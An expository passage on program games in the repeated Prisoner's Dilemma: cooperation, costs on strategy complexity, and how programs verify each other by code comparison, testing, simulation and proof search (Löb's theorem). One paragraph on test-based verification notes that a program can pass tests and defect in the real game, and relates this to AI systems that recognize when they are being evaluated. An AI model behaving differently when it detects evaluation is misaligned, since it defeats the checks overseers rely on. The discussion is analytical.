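| Prisoner's Dilemma | Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Bully (always defects) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Chicken | Bully (always defects) | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

(Alternating between the two actions earns the follower 2.5 against tit-for-tat in either game, so steady cooperation is still its best reply.)

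A follower that has learned how tit-for-tat behaves cooperates, as Axelrod predicted. In Chicken, a follower that has learned how Bully behaves also cooperates, because giving way is better than a crash. Both leaders profit from being understood correctly, but Bully earns more than tit-for-tat would, and its follower gets half as much as it would with tit-for-tat.

Littman and Stone's simulations produced results close to these figures. Each ran for 30,000 rounds, and the followers chose at random a tenth of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat averaged 2.95 points with a follower that could remember its own previous move, while two such followers averaged only 1.20 with each other. Tit-for-tat averaged 1.38 with a follower that had no memory, because that follower could not connect a punishment with the defection that had caused it. Bully can be easier to understand than tit-for-tat,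 since its behavior never changes and a learner needs no memory to discover it. In Chicken, it averaged about 3.37 with either kind of follower.

But a leader needs a follower. When two bullies meet in Chicken, each gets 1 point per round indefinitely. Two learners can sometimes learn to cooperate without a leader. According to Anwar and Georgalos's summary, *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found Q-learning algorithms that sustained cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, often by repeating an action that had scored well and switching after one that had not.

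In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a bully that always defects gains nothing from being recognized, but one that sometimes cooperates can. Hilbe and colleagues wrote such a program for an experiment with people, which *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyzes. The program defects in the first round and whenever its opponent defected in the previous one. If the opponent cooperated, it cooperates with probability 0.692 if it also cooperated and 0.538 if it defected. The experiment used Axelrod's payoffs, at 10 euro cents a point. Against someone who always cooperates, the program cooperates about 64% of the time and averages 37 cents a round, while the opponent averages 19. Someone who always defects gets 10. An opponent who understands the program and wants money therefore does better to cooperate than to defect, even though the program earns about twice as much.

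A clear strategy helps an agent when the opponent's best reply to it is to cooperate. Unconditional cooperation doesn't meet this condition, because the opponent does better by defecting, but a strategy that takes most of the gains can.

### Language models as opponents

Some language models barely react to what the other player does, so playing a clear strategy against them would achieve little. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in ten games about cooperation, including several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection. For OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano, the figures were 2% and 1%. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%), so tit-for-tat's rewards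 and punishments would have had the opposite of their intended effect. Claude's figures don't show that it recognized its opponent's strategy, because a model can respond to the last move without identifying the strategy behind it.

Changing the opponent's strategy mid-game tests adaptation more directly. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, report that the best model took 3.7 rounds to recover from such a switch, compared with 5.4 for people. But they had only ten human participants, and elsewhere in the paper they say that the models adapted more slowly than people.

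Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, measured whether a model recognized its opponent's strategy. The model, a small open one with 14 billion parameters, played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed strategies. The researchers showed it the payoffs and the last ten rounds, and told it there was a 70% chance of another round. They interrupted its written reasoning at many points with multiple-choice questions about which strategy it faced and what it would do.

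When the opponent always cooperated, the model correctly identified it by the end of its reasoning 88% of the time, and usually went on to defect, which was the best reply. It identified tit-for-tat only 51% of the time. When it did, it tended to cooperate, as expected from Axelrod's argument. Otherwise, it often mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects, and defected in return. This was a mistake because, with a 70% chance of another round, continuing in mutual defection with tit-for-tat earns 3.3 points on average, while switching to steady cooperation earns 7.

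More reasoning did not help the model against tit-for-tat. The probability it assigned to cooperating fell from 0.71 before it reasoned to 0.35 afterward. In nearly 95% of the rounds that ended with a wrong identification, it had reached the right answer earlier and then abandoned it. Its average confidence that it faced tit-for-tat also fell, from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten. Larger models may do better, but part of the difficulty comes from tit-for-tat itself. Because tit-for-tat copies its opponent, a player that keeps defecting sees only defection in return, just as it would against a program that always defects. To discover that tit-for-tat would reward cooperation, that player has to cooperate at least once and accept a round with no points.

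## Does a cost on complexity support cooperation or undermine it?

A simple strategy can benefit an agent even if nobody else understands it, because it takes fewer resources to run. Tit-for-tat is a short rule, but *Body-Reservoir Governance in Repeated Games* (2026) points out that a player using it must still classify the opponent's last move, recall the rule and select the reply in every round, all of which takes energy. A player who always cooperates can skip these steps. A cost on complexity therefore doesn't automatically favor tit-for-tat, and whether it favors cooperation at all depends on which strategies it penalizes.

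### Counting states

In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) represented each strategy as a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, and measured the strategy's complexity by counting those states. Each state specifies a move, and a transition rule gives the next state for each move the opponent could make. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one that cooperates and one that defects. It starts in the cooperating state, switches to the defecting state when the opponent defects, and returns when the opponent cooperates.

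| Strategy | States | States it uses against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 1 |
| Grim | 2 | 1 |
| Punish a defection for three rounds, then cooperate again | 4 | 1 |

The number of states in an automaton can differ greatly from the length of the equivalent code. A program that cooperates for a million rounds and then defects fits on one line, but the equivalent automaton needs over a million states because it can only keep count by changing state. Rubinstein, who measured complexity by the number of states, called this measure naive and noted that it ignores how complicated the transition rule is.

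### How retaliation disappears

In Rubinstein's model, two players each choose an automaton to play a game that never ends. Each player wants the highest average points per round and, between automata that earn the same average, prefers the one with fewer states. Every state counts, including those the automaton never uses.

Even this tiny cost on complexity is enough to destabilize a pair of tit-for-tat players. They cooperate in every round, so neither machine ever enters its defecting state. Either player could switch to always cooperating, earn the same 3 points and save a state. The same is true of Grim. Because the threat of retaliation works, the players never carry it out, and a player who wants a simpler machine removes it.

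Van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, subtract *k* from a strategy's average payoff for each state it has. With Axelrod's payoffs and an endless game, the row strategy earns the following amounts against each opponent.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 − 2*k* | 3 − 2*k* | 1 − 2*k* |
| **Always cooperate** | 3 − *k* | 3 − *k* | 0 − *k* |
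| **Always defect** | 1 − *k* | 5 − *k* | 1 − *k* |

In a population that plays tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators earn *k* more than everyone else, so they spread. Defectors do badly at first because they average only 1 point against tit-for-tat, but they average 5 against unconditional cooperators. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than half of the population, defectors earn more than both kinds of cooperators and take over.

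*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) explains how this can happen even without a cost on complexity. In a population without defectors, unconditional cooperators do exactly as well as tit-for-tat players, so their numbers can grow by chance until defectors can exploit them. A cost on complexity gives unconditional cooperators an advantage because their strategy is simpler, so their numbers tend to grow steadily instead of drifting at random.

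Retaliation can be worth the added complexity if there are enough defectors. Tit-for-tat earns 1 point a round against a defector, while unconditional cooperation earns nothing, so the second state earns more than its fee, *k*, when the share of defectors exceeds *k*. With a fee of 0.01 points, slightly more than one defector in a hundred opponents is enough. Retaliation erodes when defectors become rarer than that. Rubinstein compared this to institutions and human abilities that decay when people don't use them regularly.

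Rubinstein proved that steady mutual cooperation can't be a solution of his game. In a solution, as he defines it, neither player would want to change machines at any point during play, so a machine can keep only the states it will go on using forever. Apart from permanent defection, the only solutions are fixed sequences in which the players take turns exploiting each other. A machine needs all its states to keep its place in such a sequence, and it can punish a deviation with those same states, so the threat requires no extra states. The payoffs were 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. Taking equal turns therefore earns each player an average of 1 point a round, half of what they would get by cooperating.

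### A limit instead of a fee

Neyman reached a much more favorable conclusion a year earlier in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). He studied games with a known last round, where cooperation normally unravels from the end, and he limited the number of states instead of penalizing them. To exploit tit-for-tat in the last of *T* rounds, a machine has to cooperate *T* − 1 times and then defect. Tit-for-tat cooperates throughout those earlier rounds, so the machine needs a separate state for every round to keep count. A machine with fewer than *T* states can't do this, so the unraveling doesn't start.

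The theorem also covers much larger machines. *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, a later survey by Neyman, states that for any positive whole number *m*, if the game is long enough and both players' limits lie between the *m*-th root of *T* and the *m*-th power of *T*, there is an equilibrium in which average payoffs are within 1/*m* of full cooperation. For *m* = 3 and 1,000 rounds, the range would run from 10 states to a billion. Machines with more than *T* states can count the rounds, so tit-for-tat is no longer enough, and the players in Neyman's equilibrium choose their machines at random. If the limits grow exponentially with the length of the game, they stop having any effect, and constant defection is again the only equilibrium outcome.

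Halpern and Pass, in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), distinguish models that limit computation from models that make it costly, and this distinction explains most of the disagreement between Neyman and Rubinstein. Neyman limits the number of states but puts no cost on those within the limit, so a player gains nothing by dropping tit-for-tat's second state. The limit can stop a player from counting far enough to defect in the last round. Rubinstein puts a cost on every state, including the one tit-for-tat uses to retaliate.

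A cost on complexity harms cooperation when it falls on retaliation, but it can also support cooperation when it falls on the calculations that exploitation requires. In *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), Halpern and Pass charge for memory but let machines as simple as tit-for-tat run for free. Defecting in the last of *N* rounds gains 2 points, which are worth only 2*w*ᴺ at the start of the game, where *w* is again the value of the next round relative to the current one. If the extra memory needed to count the rounds costs at least that much, tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself (for *w* above one half and more than two rounds).

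### What evolution selects

*Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1991) studies machines like Rubinstein's in an evolving population. It finds that a population with a single type of machine passes its test of stability only if it maximizes the players' total payoff, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means cooperating in all but some opening rounds. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) applies the standard test of evolutionary stability to the same kind of machines and finds that the only stable one always defects.

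The tests differ in when they take complexity into account. Suppose a few tit-for-tat players enter a population of defectors. Against a defector, both strategies average 1 point, since tit-for-tat's loss in the first round doesn't affect its average over an endless game. Binmore and Samuelson's test then compares how the two strategies do against the newcomers. Tit-for-tat gets 3 points and always defecting gets 1, so the newcomers can spread. Volij's test compares the number of states before it considers payoffs against the newcomers. The defectors have one state fewer, so they win regardless of how well the newcomers do with one another.

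If the fee has a definite size, we can say when each order makes sense. Suppose newcomers make up a share *e* of the population. Tit-for-tat gains 2*e* points a round from meeting other newcomers and loses an extra *k* to the fee for its second state, so it spreads if *e* is greater than *k*/2. Binmore and Samuelson's order makes sense when the fee is negligible compared with the share of newcomers, and Volij's when newcomers are so rare that even a tiny fee matters more.

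Tit-for-tat itself fails Binmore and Samuelson's test, because always cooperating gets the same payoffs with one state fewer. A machine they call tat-for-tit passes. It starts by defecting and then changes its move whenever the opponent has just defected. Two copies defect once and then cooperate forever, so each machine uses both of its states. Unconditional cooperators can't invade, because tat-for-tit never stops defecting against them. A constant defector averages 1.5 points against it with Rubinstein's payoffs, less than the 2 from cooperating. (With Axelrod's payoffs, a constant defector would average exactly 3, as much as a cooperator, so the machine would need a longer punishment.)

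Rubinstein had already described a machine that carries out its punishment at the start of the game. Two such machines are in equilibrium if the players choose their machines once and for all, as *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) later required. The pair fails Rubinstein's stricter test because the players would want to drop the punishing state right after the opening.

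van Veelen and García proved that opening with a defection is a general requirement in games that can end after any round. If states cost anything at all, every machine that newcomers can't outperform must defect on its first move. The states it uses to punish must also have a use in normal play, and the opening is where they get one. The machine then punishes a defection by going back to the beginning. In a game that pays 2 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 3 for exploiting a cooperator, a cooperative machine needs at least two opening defections. These machines are not nice in Axelrod's sense, and an opponent who meets one for the first time sees a defector. The opening works much like the handshakes that TF1 and TF2 developed in training.

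Cooperation can break down even among tat-for-tit players. Volij's proof rewires any machine with two or more states so that it ignores its opponent's moves. The rewired tat-for-tit defects once and then always cooperates. It has the same number of states as the original and makes the same moves in a population of tat-for-tit players, so it can spread by chance until defectors can exploit it. Cooper (1996), in *Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity*, found that almost any level of cooperation can be stable if the cost of complexity is small but definite. Volij attributed this result to Cooper's weaker test of stability, which a machine passes even if newcomers do equally well.

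These results describe which strategies can last, but not how much cooperation to expect in a population that keeps changing. In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak found that populations limited to three strategies cycle from constant defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back. Van Veelen and García point out that the cost on complexity affects how long each stage lasts. When the cost per state is low and the population is small, a single tit-for-tat player may be enough to start the move out of defection, and the population can spend most of its time playing tit-for-tat. When the cost per state is high or the population is large, the population spends most of its time defecting.

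van Veelen and García's simulations, which allowed many more strategies, fit this account. They tried fees of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 points per state, and no fee, in a game that paid 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In endless games, a fee of 0.1 was enough to reduce cooperation almost to zero. As the fee fell, cooperation rose toward the level it reached without one, which was itself below full cooperation. For a given fee, larger populations cooperated less.

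### Paying for the check in a program game

A conditional cooperator in a program game has a similar disadvantage, because it uses computing time to check its opponent and an unconditional cooperator doesn't. In Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008), if a program takes *t* steps to choose its action, its owner's payoff is multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly below 1. Fortnow suggests about 1 − 10⁻¹² for the computers of the time. A program that never stops gets a payoff of zero, so Fortnow can let players submit any program, including those with loops, which Tennenholtz banned.

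At that rate, a check that takes a billion steps reduces a payoff of 3 points to 2.997, and one that takes a trillion steps reduces it to 1.10. Beyond about 1.1 trillion steps, a player would do better to defect at once and accept 1 point. Fortnow makes a similar argument about chess. Searching every possible continuation would leave a player worse off than resigning immediately, so a sensible player looks a few moves ahead and estimates the rest. A program could also run only a partial check of its opponent's code, at the risk of misjudging the opponent.

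Fortnow proved that a small enough discount allows a wide range of equilibria. If each player can do better than the payoff the other could hold it down to, equilibrium programs can come arbitrarily close to any outcome that gives both players at least that much. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this includes mutual cooperation. Each program in his construction compares the other's code with the expected code. If they match, it plays its part in the agreed outcome. If they don't, it runs the other program to predict its move and picks the reply that gives the other player the lowest payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that reply is always to defect, so the program behaves the same way as Tennenholtz's copy-checking program. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, and the programs that produce it are among those that need the least computation.

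A cost on complexity need not eliminate the copy-checking program's check, because its partner would defect against any other program. A player who replaced the program with the bare instruction "cooperate" would save some computing time but lose all 3 points, since the partner's program reads the code and can detect that the check is missing. Tit-for-tat lacks this protection because it can't distinguish an unconditional cooperator from a copy of itself.

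A more tolerant program, which cooperates with any opponent it can show will cooperate with it, loses this protection. Its partners don't need to have the same code, so it also accepts the bare cooperator. Against this tolerant program, the bare cooperator earns 3 points, while a second tolerant program earns 3δᵗ. Two tolerant programs are therefore not in equilibrium under Fortnow's discounting, and their checks can erode as tit-for-tat's retaliation can. To prevent this, each program would also have to show that its opponent defects against defectors, which may take a much longer analysis.

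Fortnow gives an example of a player who stops checking the other player's program because checking earns it nothing. This player can guarantee itself 1 point by always taking the same action, and the agreed outcome would also give it 1 point, so it has no reason to spend even a single step reading the other program. Once it stops reading, the other player can do better by abandoning the agreement.

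The effect also depends on how running time reduces payoffs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) analyzes programs that simulate one another, where the work can at least double with each level of simulation. When it does, the average running time is infinite if the chance of stopping at each level is below one half. Such a simulation would not be worth running if each step subtracted a fixed amount from the payoff. It may still be worth running if the payoff is discounted for delay, because a very long run can't lose more than the payoff of that one game.

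Outside a strict equilibrium, a tolerant check can gain an agent more points than it loses by catching defectors, as tit-for-tat's second state does. At Fortnow's rate, a billion-step check loses 0.003 points against an opponent that would have cooperated anyway and gains about 1 point against one that always defects. It therefore scores higher than unconditional cooperation if at least about 3 in 1,000 opponents are defectors. A trillion-step check loses 1.90 points against a cooperator and gains only 0.37 against a defector, so about 84% of opponents would have to be defectors before it scored higher.

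## How can one program check what another will do?

To check what an opponent will do, a program can compare the opponent's code with a text it already has, test the opponent on sample inputs, run it on the input it will actually receive, or search for a proof of what it will do. Generally, the methods later in this list can support cooperation with a wider range of opponents but take more computing time.

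### Comparing text

The copy-checking program uses the simplest method.

```
if opponent's code == my code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The comparison takes one pass through the text, so checking a program of a million characters takes about a million steps. At Fortnow's rate, that would reduce a payoff of 3 points by about three millionths of a point.

A program can check whether the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies of a program that uses no randomness return the same action when they receive the same input, so if one cooperates, the other will too.

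When a program compares texts, a mismatch doesn't show how the opponent will act. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that an extra space, an added comment or a different programming language is enough to cause one. A player could give the program a list of acceptable texts, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that someone then has to work out in advance which programs to cooperate with.

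Searching an opponent's code for a phrase that suggests cooperation accepts more programs than requiring an exact match, but it is easy to exploit. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

### Testing on sample inputs

Tests of behavior work no matter how the opponent's code is written. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program called TitForTatBot, which tests how the opponent treats an unconditional cooperator and then treats the opponent the same way.

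```
run opponent against AlwaysCooperate
if opponent cooperated:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Each test runs the opponent once and shows what it does on that one input. But in the real game the opponent receives a different input, TitForTatBot's own code.

OBot, another program in the same library, passes TitForTatBot's test but still defects against TitForTatBot. OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. The unconditional cooperator meets this condition, so OBot cooperates with it, which leads TitForTatBot to cooperate with OBot. But TitForTatBot defects against unconditional defectors, so OBot defects against it. OBot gets 5 points and TitForTatBot gets none, although nothing in OBot's code is aimed at deceiving a tester.

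More tests might catch OBot, but they can't solve the general problem, which Duclaux and colleagues describe with the notion of undetectable deviations. Let π be any program a player might submit, μ any input that program might receive in the game, and *x* any action. The player has undetectable deviations if there is always another program, ρ, that meets two conditions:

1. The opponent's program receives the same information about ρ as about π.
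2. ρ takes action *x* on input μ.

When test results are the only information, ρ is easy to write as long as μ is not one of the test inputs. The player copies π and adds the line "if the input is μ, do *x*".

Suppose two players rely on such tests and their programs cooperate. Either player could switch to a program that gives the same answers on every test but defects in the real game. The other program would get the same test results and still cooperate, so the player who switched would earn 5 points instead of 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither chooses a program at random, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

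Testing can deter defection only if a program can't tell the test inputs from the input it receives in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues note the same concern about AI systems that recognize when they are being evaluated. The condition is especially hard to meet in a program game, because the opponent can read the tester's code, including its list of test inputs. The obvious remedy is to test the opponent on the tester's own code, since that is the input it will receive in the real game.

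### Running the opponent

```
run opponent against me
if opponent cooperated:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

An opponent that uses no randomness will behave the same way in the simulation as in the game, because it receives the same input in both. Simulation works against any opponent that returns an answer without running a simulation of its own. But if two programs simulate each other, neither ever returns an answer.

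```
A runs B against A
    B runs A against B
        A runs B against A
            B runs A against B
                ...
```

A time limit would end this regress, but it wouldn't let the programs cooperate safely. Suppose each program stops its simulation after a million steps and defects if it has no answer by then. The simulated program needs slightly more than a million steps to answer, because it runs its own million-step simulation and also has to start that simulation and return a result. The outer simulation therefore stops before it produces an answer, and both programs defect. If they cooperated by default instead, an opponent could exploit them by idling for a million steps before defecting.

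In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) gives a simple solution, a program that cooperates with some small probability without running its opponent, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies the opponent's action. If that probability is 5%, two such programs run 19 nested simulations on average before one cooperates without running its opponent, and each program above it in the chain then copies that cooperation. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent. Against this program, an opponent that always defects gets 1.2 points on average, while one that always cooperates gets 3.

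With three or more players, each program has several opponents to simulate, so a small chance of stopping may not be enough to end the simulations. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go.

Simulation gives the same result for two programs that behave identically, however different their code is. It also works on programs that nobody can interpret, such as large neural networks. But the opponent has to finish running for simulation to work, and a program that simulates a slow opponent is at least as slow.

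### Searching for a proof

A reader can often tell what a program will do without running it. If a program counts to a trillion and then cooperates, the reader can see without doing the counting that it will cooperate. A program can reason this way if it has a formal proof system, a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check every step. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, or an extension of it. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so the system can express statements about them.

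The proof-searching cooperator tries every text up to a length limit, *k*. Its pseudocode here follows *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022), which calls it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

```
for each text of at most k characters:
    if the text is a valid proof that opponent cooperates with me:
        cooperate and stop
defect
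```

No opponent can exploit this program if its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. The program cooperates only after it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, so the opponent does cooperate. The program therefore never gets the 0 points of a lone cooperator, whatever the opponent is and however small *k* is. This guarantee also depends on the software that checks the proofs, because an opponent might be able to exploit a bug that made the software accept an invalid proof.

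A small *k* makes the program safe but uncooperative. If *k* is 10 characters, the program can't prove anything useful, so it defects even against an unconditional cooperator. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters would be plenty to prove what a program that always takes the same action will do, and that a hardworking undergraduate could probably write out such a proof by hand.

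Finding the proof takes the most computation. Critch and colleagues' code tries every string made from 100 printable characters, so a limit of 50 characters would allow about 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. Real theorem provers use heuristics to search much more efficiently. The results below don't depend on the order of the search, and the program would finish almost at once if it tried the right proof first.

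### Why two proof-searching programs cooperate

When two of these programs meet, both cooperate if *k* is large enough, even though each seems to wait for the other, as in the simulation regress. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the searches would fail and both programs would defect. Vladimir Slepnev first proved mutual cooperation for a version without a length limit, which Barasz and colleagues call FairBot.

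The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove the following about some statement P: if P has a proof, then P is true. According to Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself. In symbols, let ⊢ P mean that the system proves P, and let □P be the statement, written in the system's own language, that P has a proof. The theorem is then:

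If ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

Löb's theorem implies that a sound system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because we might expect the system to prove this for every statement. For example, let P be 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" just means that the system has no proof of 0 = 1, or in other words that it is consistent. If the system could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

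To apply the theorem to two copies of the proof-searching cooperator, let P be the statement that they cooperate with each other, and ignore the length limit for now. If P has a proof, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate, so P is true. The proof system can prove this implication from the code alone, which gives ⊢ (□P → P). By Löb's theorem, P then has a proof, which both programs find, so they cooperate.

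Barasz and colleagues show that the two programs don't need to have the same code. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The system can prove each of these lines:

1. □A → B and □B → A, because each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), which combines the two parts of line 1.
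3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

The programs can even be in different programming languages or use different proof systems, as long as the systems have enough in common.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows why neither program has to go first. It uses a sentence that refers to itself, Ψ, which means "if Ψ has a proof, then P is true". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences. The argument then has four steps:

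1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Together with Ψ, this gives a proof of P.
2. By assumption, if P has a proof, then P is true. So if Ψ has a proof, then P is true.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is Ψ itself, so the system has now proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, step 2 shows that P is true.

The system can carry out all of these steps, so the result is a proof of P. The proof uses only the fact that the programs cooperate if they find a suitable proof, and it never traces through either program's search. A simulation, by contrast, has to carry out the other program's computation, including any simulation inside it.

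The same argument works for defection. Critch and colleagues also studied a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. It seems more generous, but for large *k* two copies of it defect against each other, because a proof that they defect would make them defect. A designer who wants cooperation therefore has to write a program that defects unless it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

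Oesterheld described to Filan a variant whose cooperation with itself is easier to understand. It searches for a proof that if it cooperates, the opponent will cooperate too. For two exact copies, both halves of this statement are equivalent, so the proof is simple. The variant is just as hard to exploit, because when it cooperates, the statement it has proved implies that the opponent does too.

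### How long the proofs have to be

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a version with limits. Let □ₙP be the statement that P has a proof of at most *n* characters, and let p(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two proof-searching cooperators with limit *k* cooperate with each other". Suppose the system can prove, for all *k* above some value, that

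□ₙ p(*k*) → p(*k*), where *n* = f(*k*).

If f(*k*) grows fast enough, the system can prove p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. For the proof-searching cooperator, f(*k*) is *k*.

How fast f(*k*) must grow depends mainly on how many digits it takes to write *k*. A single general proof of fixed length covers every *k* above the threshold. Applying it to a particular *k* means writing out *k*, which takes roughly log *k* digits, so a limit of *k* characters eventually leaves plenty of room. The system also has to check its own proofs, as in step 1 of the argument for Löb's theorem. If checking a proof of *m* characters takes a further proof of E(*m*) characters, f(*k*) has to grow faster than E(*c* log *k*) for every constant *c*.

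Critch and colleagues assumed that E(*m*) is proportional to *m*. Duclaux and colleagues proved, for a specific proof system, that E(*m*) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, which is still slow enough. They checked the whole argument in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The proof of this bound takes up 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines.

They proved that a threshold for *k* exists but did not calculate it. Their bound alone can't show that the threshold is small, because (log₂ *k*)¹⁶ exceeds *k* until *k* reaches about 3 × 10³². Much lower limits may work in practice.

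Critch proved that two differently written programs, even with different limits, cooperate once both limits are high enough, provided each program lengthens its search to allow for the length of the opponent's code. The result extends to programs that use chance. Suppose each program cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that the other cooperates with at least that probability. With a large enough *k*, both cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, which is 90% when *q* is 95%.

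But if the program can't find a proof of its opponent's behavior within the limit, it defects. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it rewards agents for being legible as well as cooperative. Oesterheld questioned how many real programs anyone can prove things about. Filan replied that the proofs may be best understood as a model of agents with good reasons for their beliefs about each other, though neither was sure that anything like Löb's theorem would hold for such beliefs.

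| Method | Cost | Differences in code it tolerates | What the inspected program must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing text | One pass through the code | None, not even an extra space | Identical to the expected text |
| Testing on sample inputs | One run of the opponent per test | Any that don't change the test results | It finishes every test and acts the same way in the real game |
| Running the opponent, with a small chance of cooperating without looking | 19 nested simulations on average between two such programs if the chance is 5% | Any that don't change how it acts towards the program running it | It finishes running, but nobody needs to understand its code |
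| Searching for a proof | Exponential in the length of the proof if the program tries every text | Any that still allow a proof within the limit | It cooperates, and a proof of this fits within the limit |

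## Is short code easier to verify than long code?

A proof-searching cooperator defects unless a proof of its opponent's cooperation fits within its length limit. An agent that wants it to cooperate therefore needs code that allows short proofs about its behavior. Short code is not always easier to verify. There are programs of a few lines that nobody has managed to analyze, while some programs with a million entries are easy to check.

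### What Rice's theorem rules out

No checker can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will cooperate. If one could, we could also use it to decide whether any given program M eventually stops. We would write a new program that runs M to the end and then cooperates, and check whether the new program cooperates. It does so only if M stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

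Henry Gordon Rice extended the argument to behavior in general in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. According to Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide whether a program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether the code contains an if-then statement or matches another file.

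The theorem is less of an obstacle if every program is certain to stop, either because the language has no loops, as in Tennenholtz's, or because the rules of the game cut off every program after a million steps. A reader can then find out what a program does against a particular opponent by running it. Questions about all opponents at once can still be undecidable. For example, a program could count the characters in its opponent's code, run M for that many steps, and defect if M has stopped by then. This program always stops, but it cooperates with every opponent only if M runs forever.

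Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out verifying programs that were chosen because they are easy to analyze. A checker can avoid mistakes if it doesn't have to answer every time. The proof-searching cooperator does this by defecting whenever it finds no proof.

The theorem does imply that a program's length can be an extremely poor guide to how hard the program is to verify. Suppose a computable formula gave the maximum length of proof needed to show that a program of *n* characters cooperates. A checker could then decide whether any given program cooperates by trying every text up to that length, but Rice's theorem rules out such a checker. So no computable formula based on length alone, however fast it grows, can set an upper limit on the work needed to verify a program.

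### Tiny programs that are hard to analyze

The busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows how small a hard program can be. It concerns Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. With five states and two symbols, a machine's whole program is a table of ten instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol. This one fits in 34 characters:

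```
1RB1LC_1RC1RB_1RD0LE_1LA1LD_---0LA
```

When the machine is in state A and reads a 0, the first instruction, 1RB, makes it write a 1, move right and switch to state B. The dashes mark a missing instruction, which stops the machine. If the tape starts with only zeros, this machine stops after 47,176,870 steps. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found it in 1989, but for 35 years nobody could prove that it runs longer than any other five-state machine that eventually stops.

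Such a proof has to settle whether each of the other machines stops, and there are about 16.7 trillion of them. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration did this. The collaboration left out machines that differed from others only in instructions they never reach or in the names of their states, which reduced the number to check to 181,385,789. In 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released the complete proof in Coq, a language that, like Lean, lets a computer check every step.

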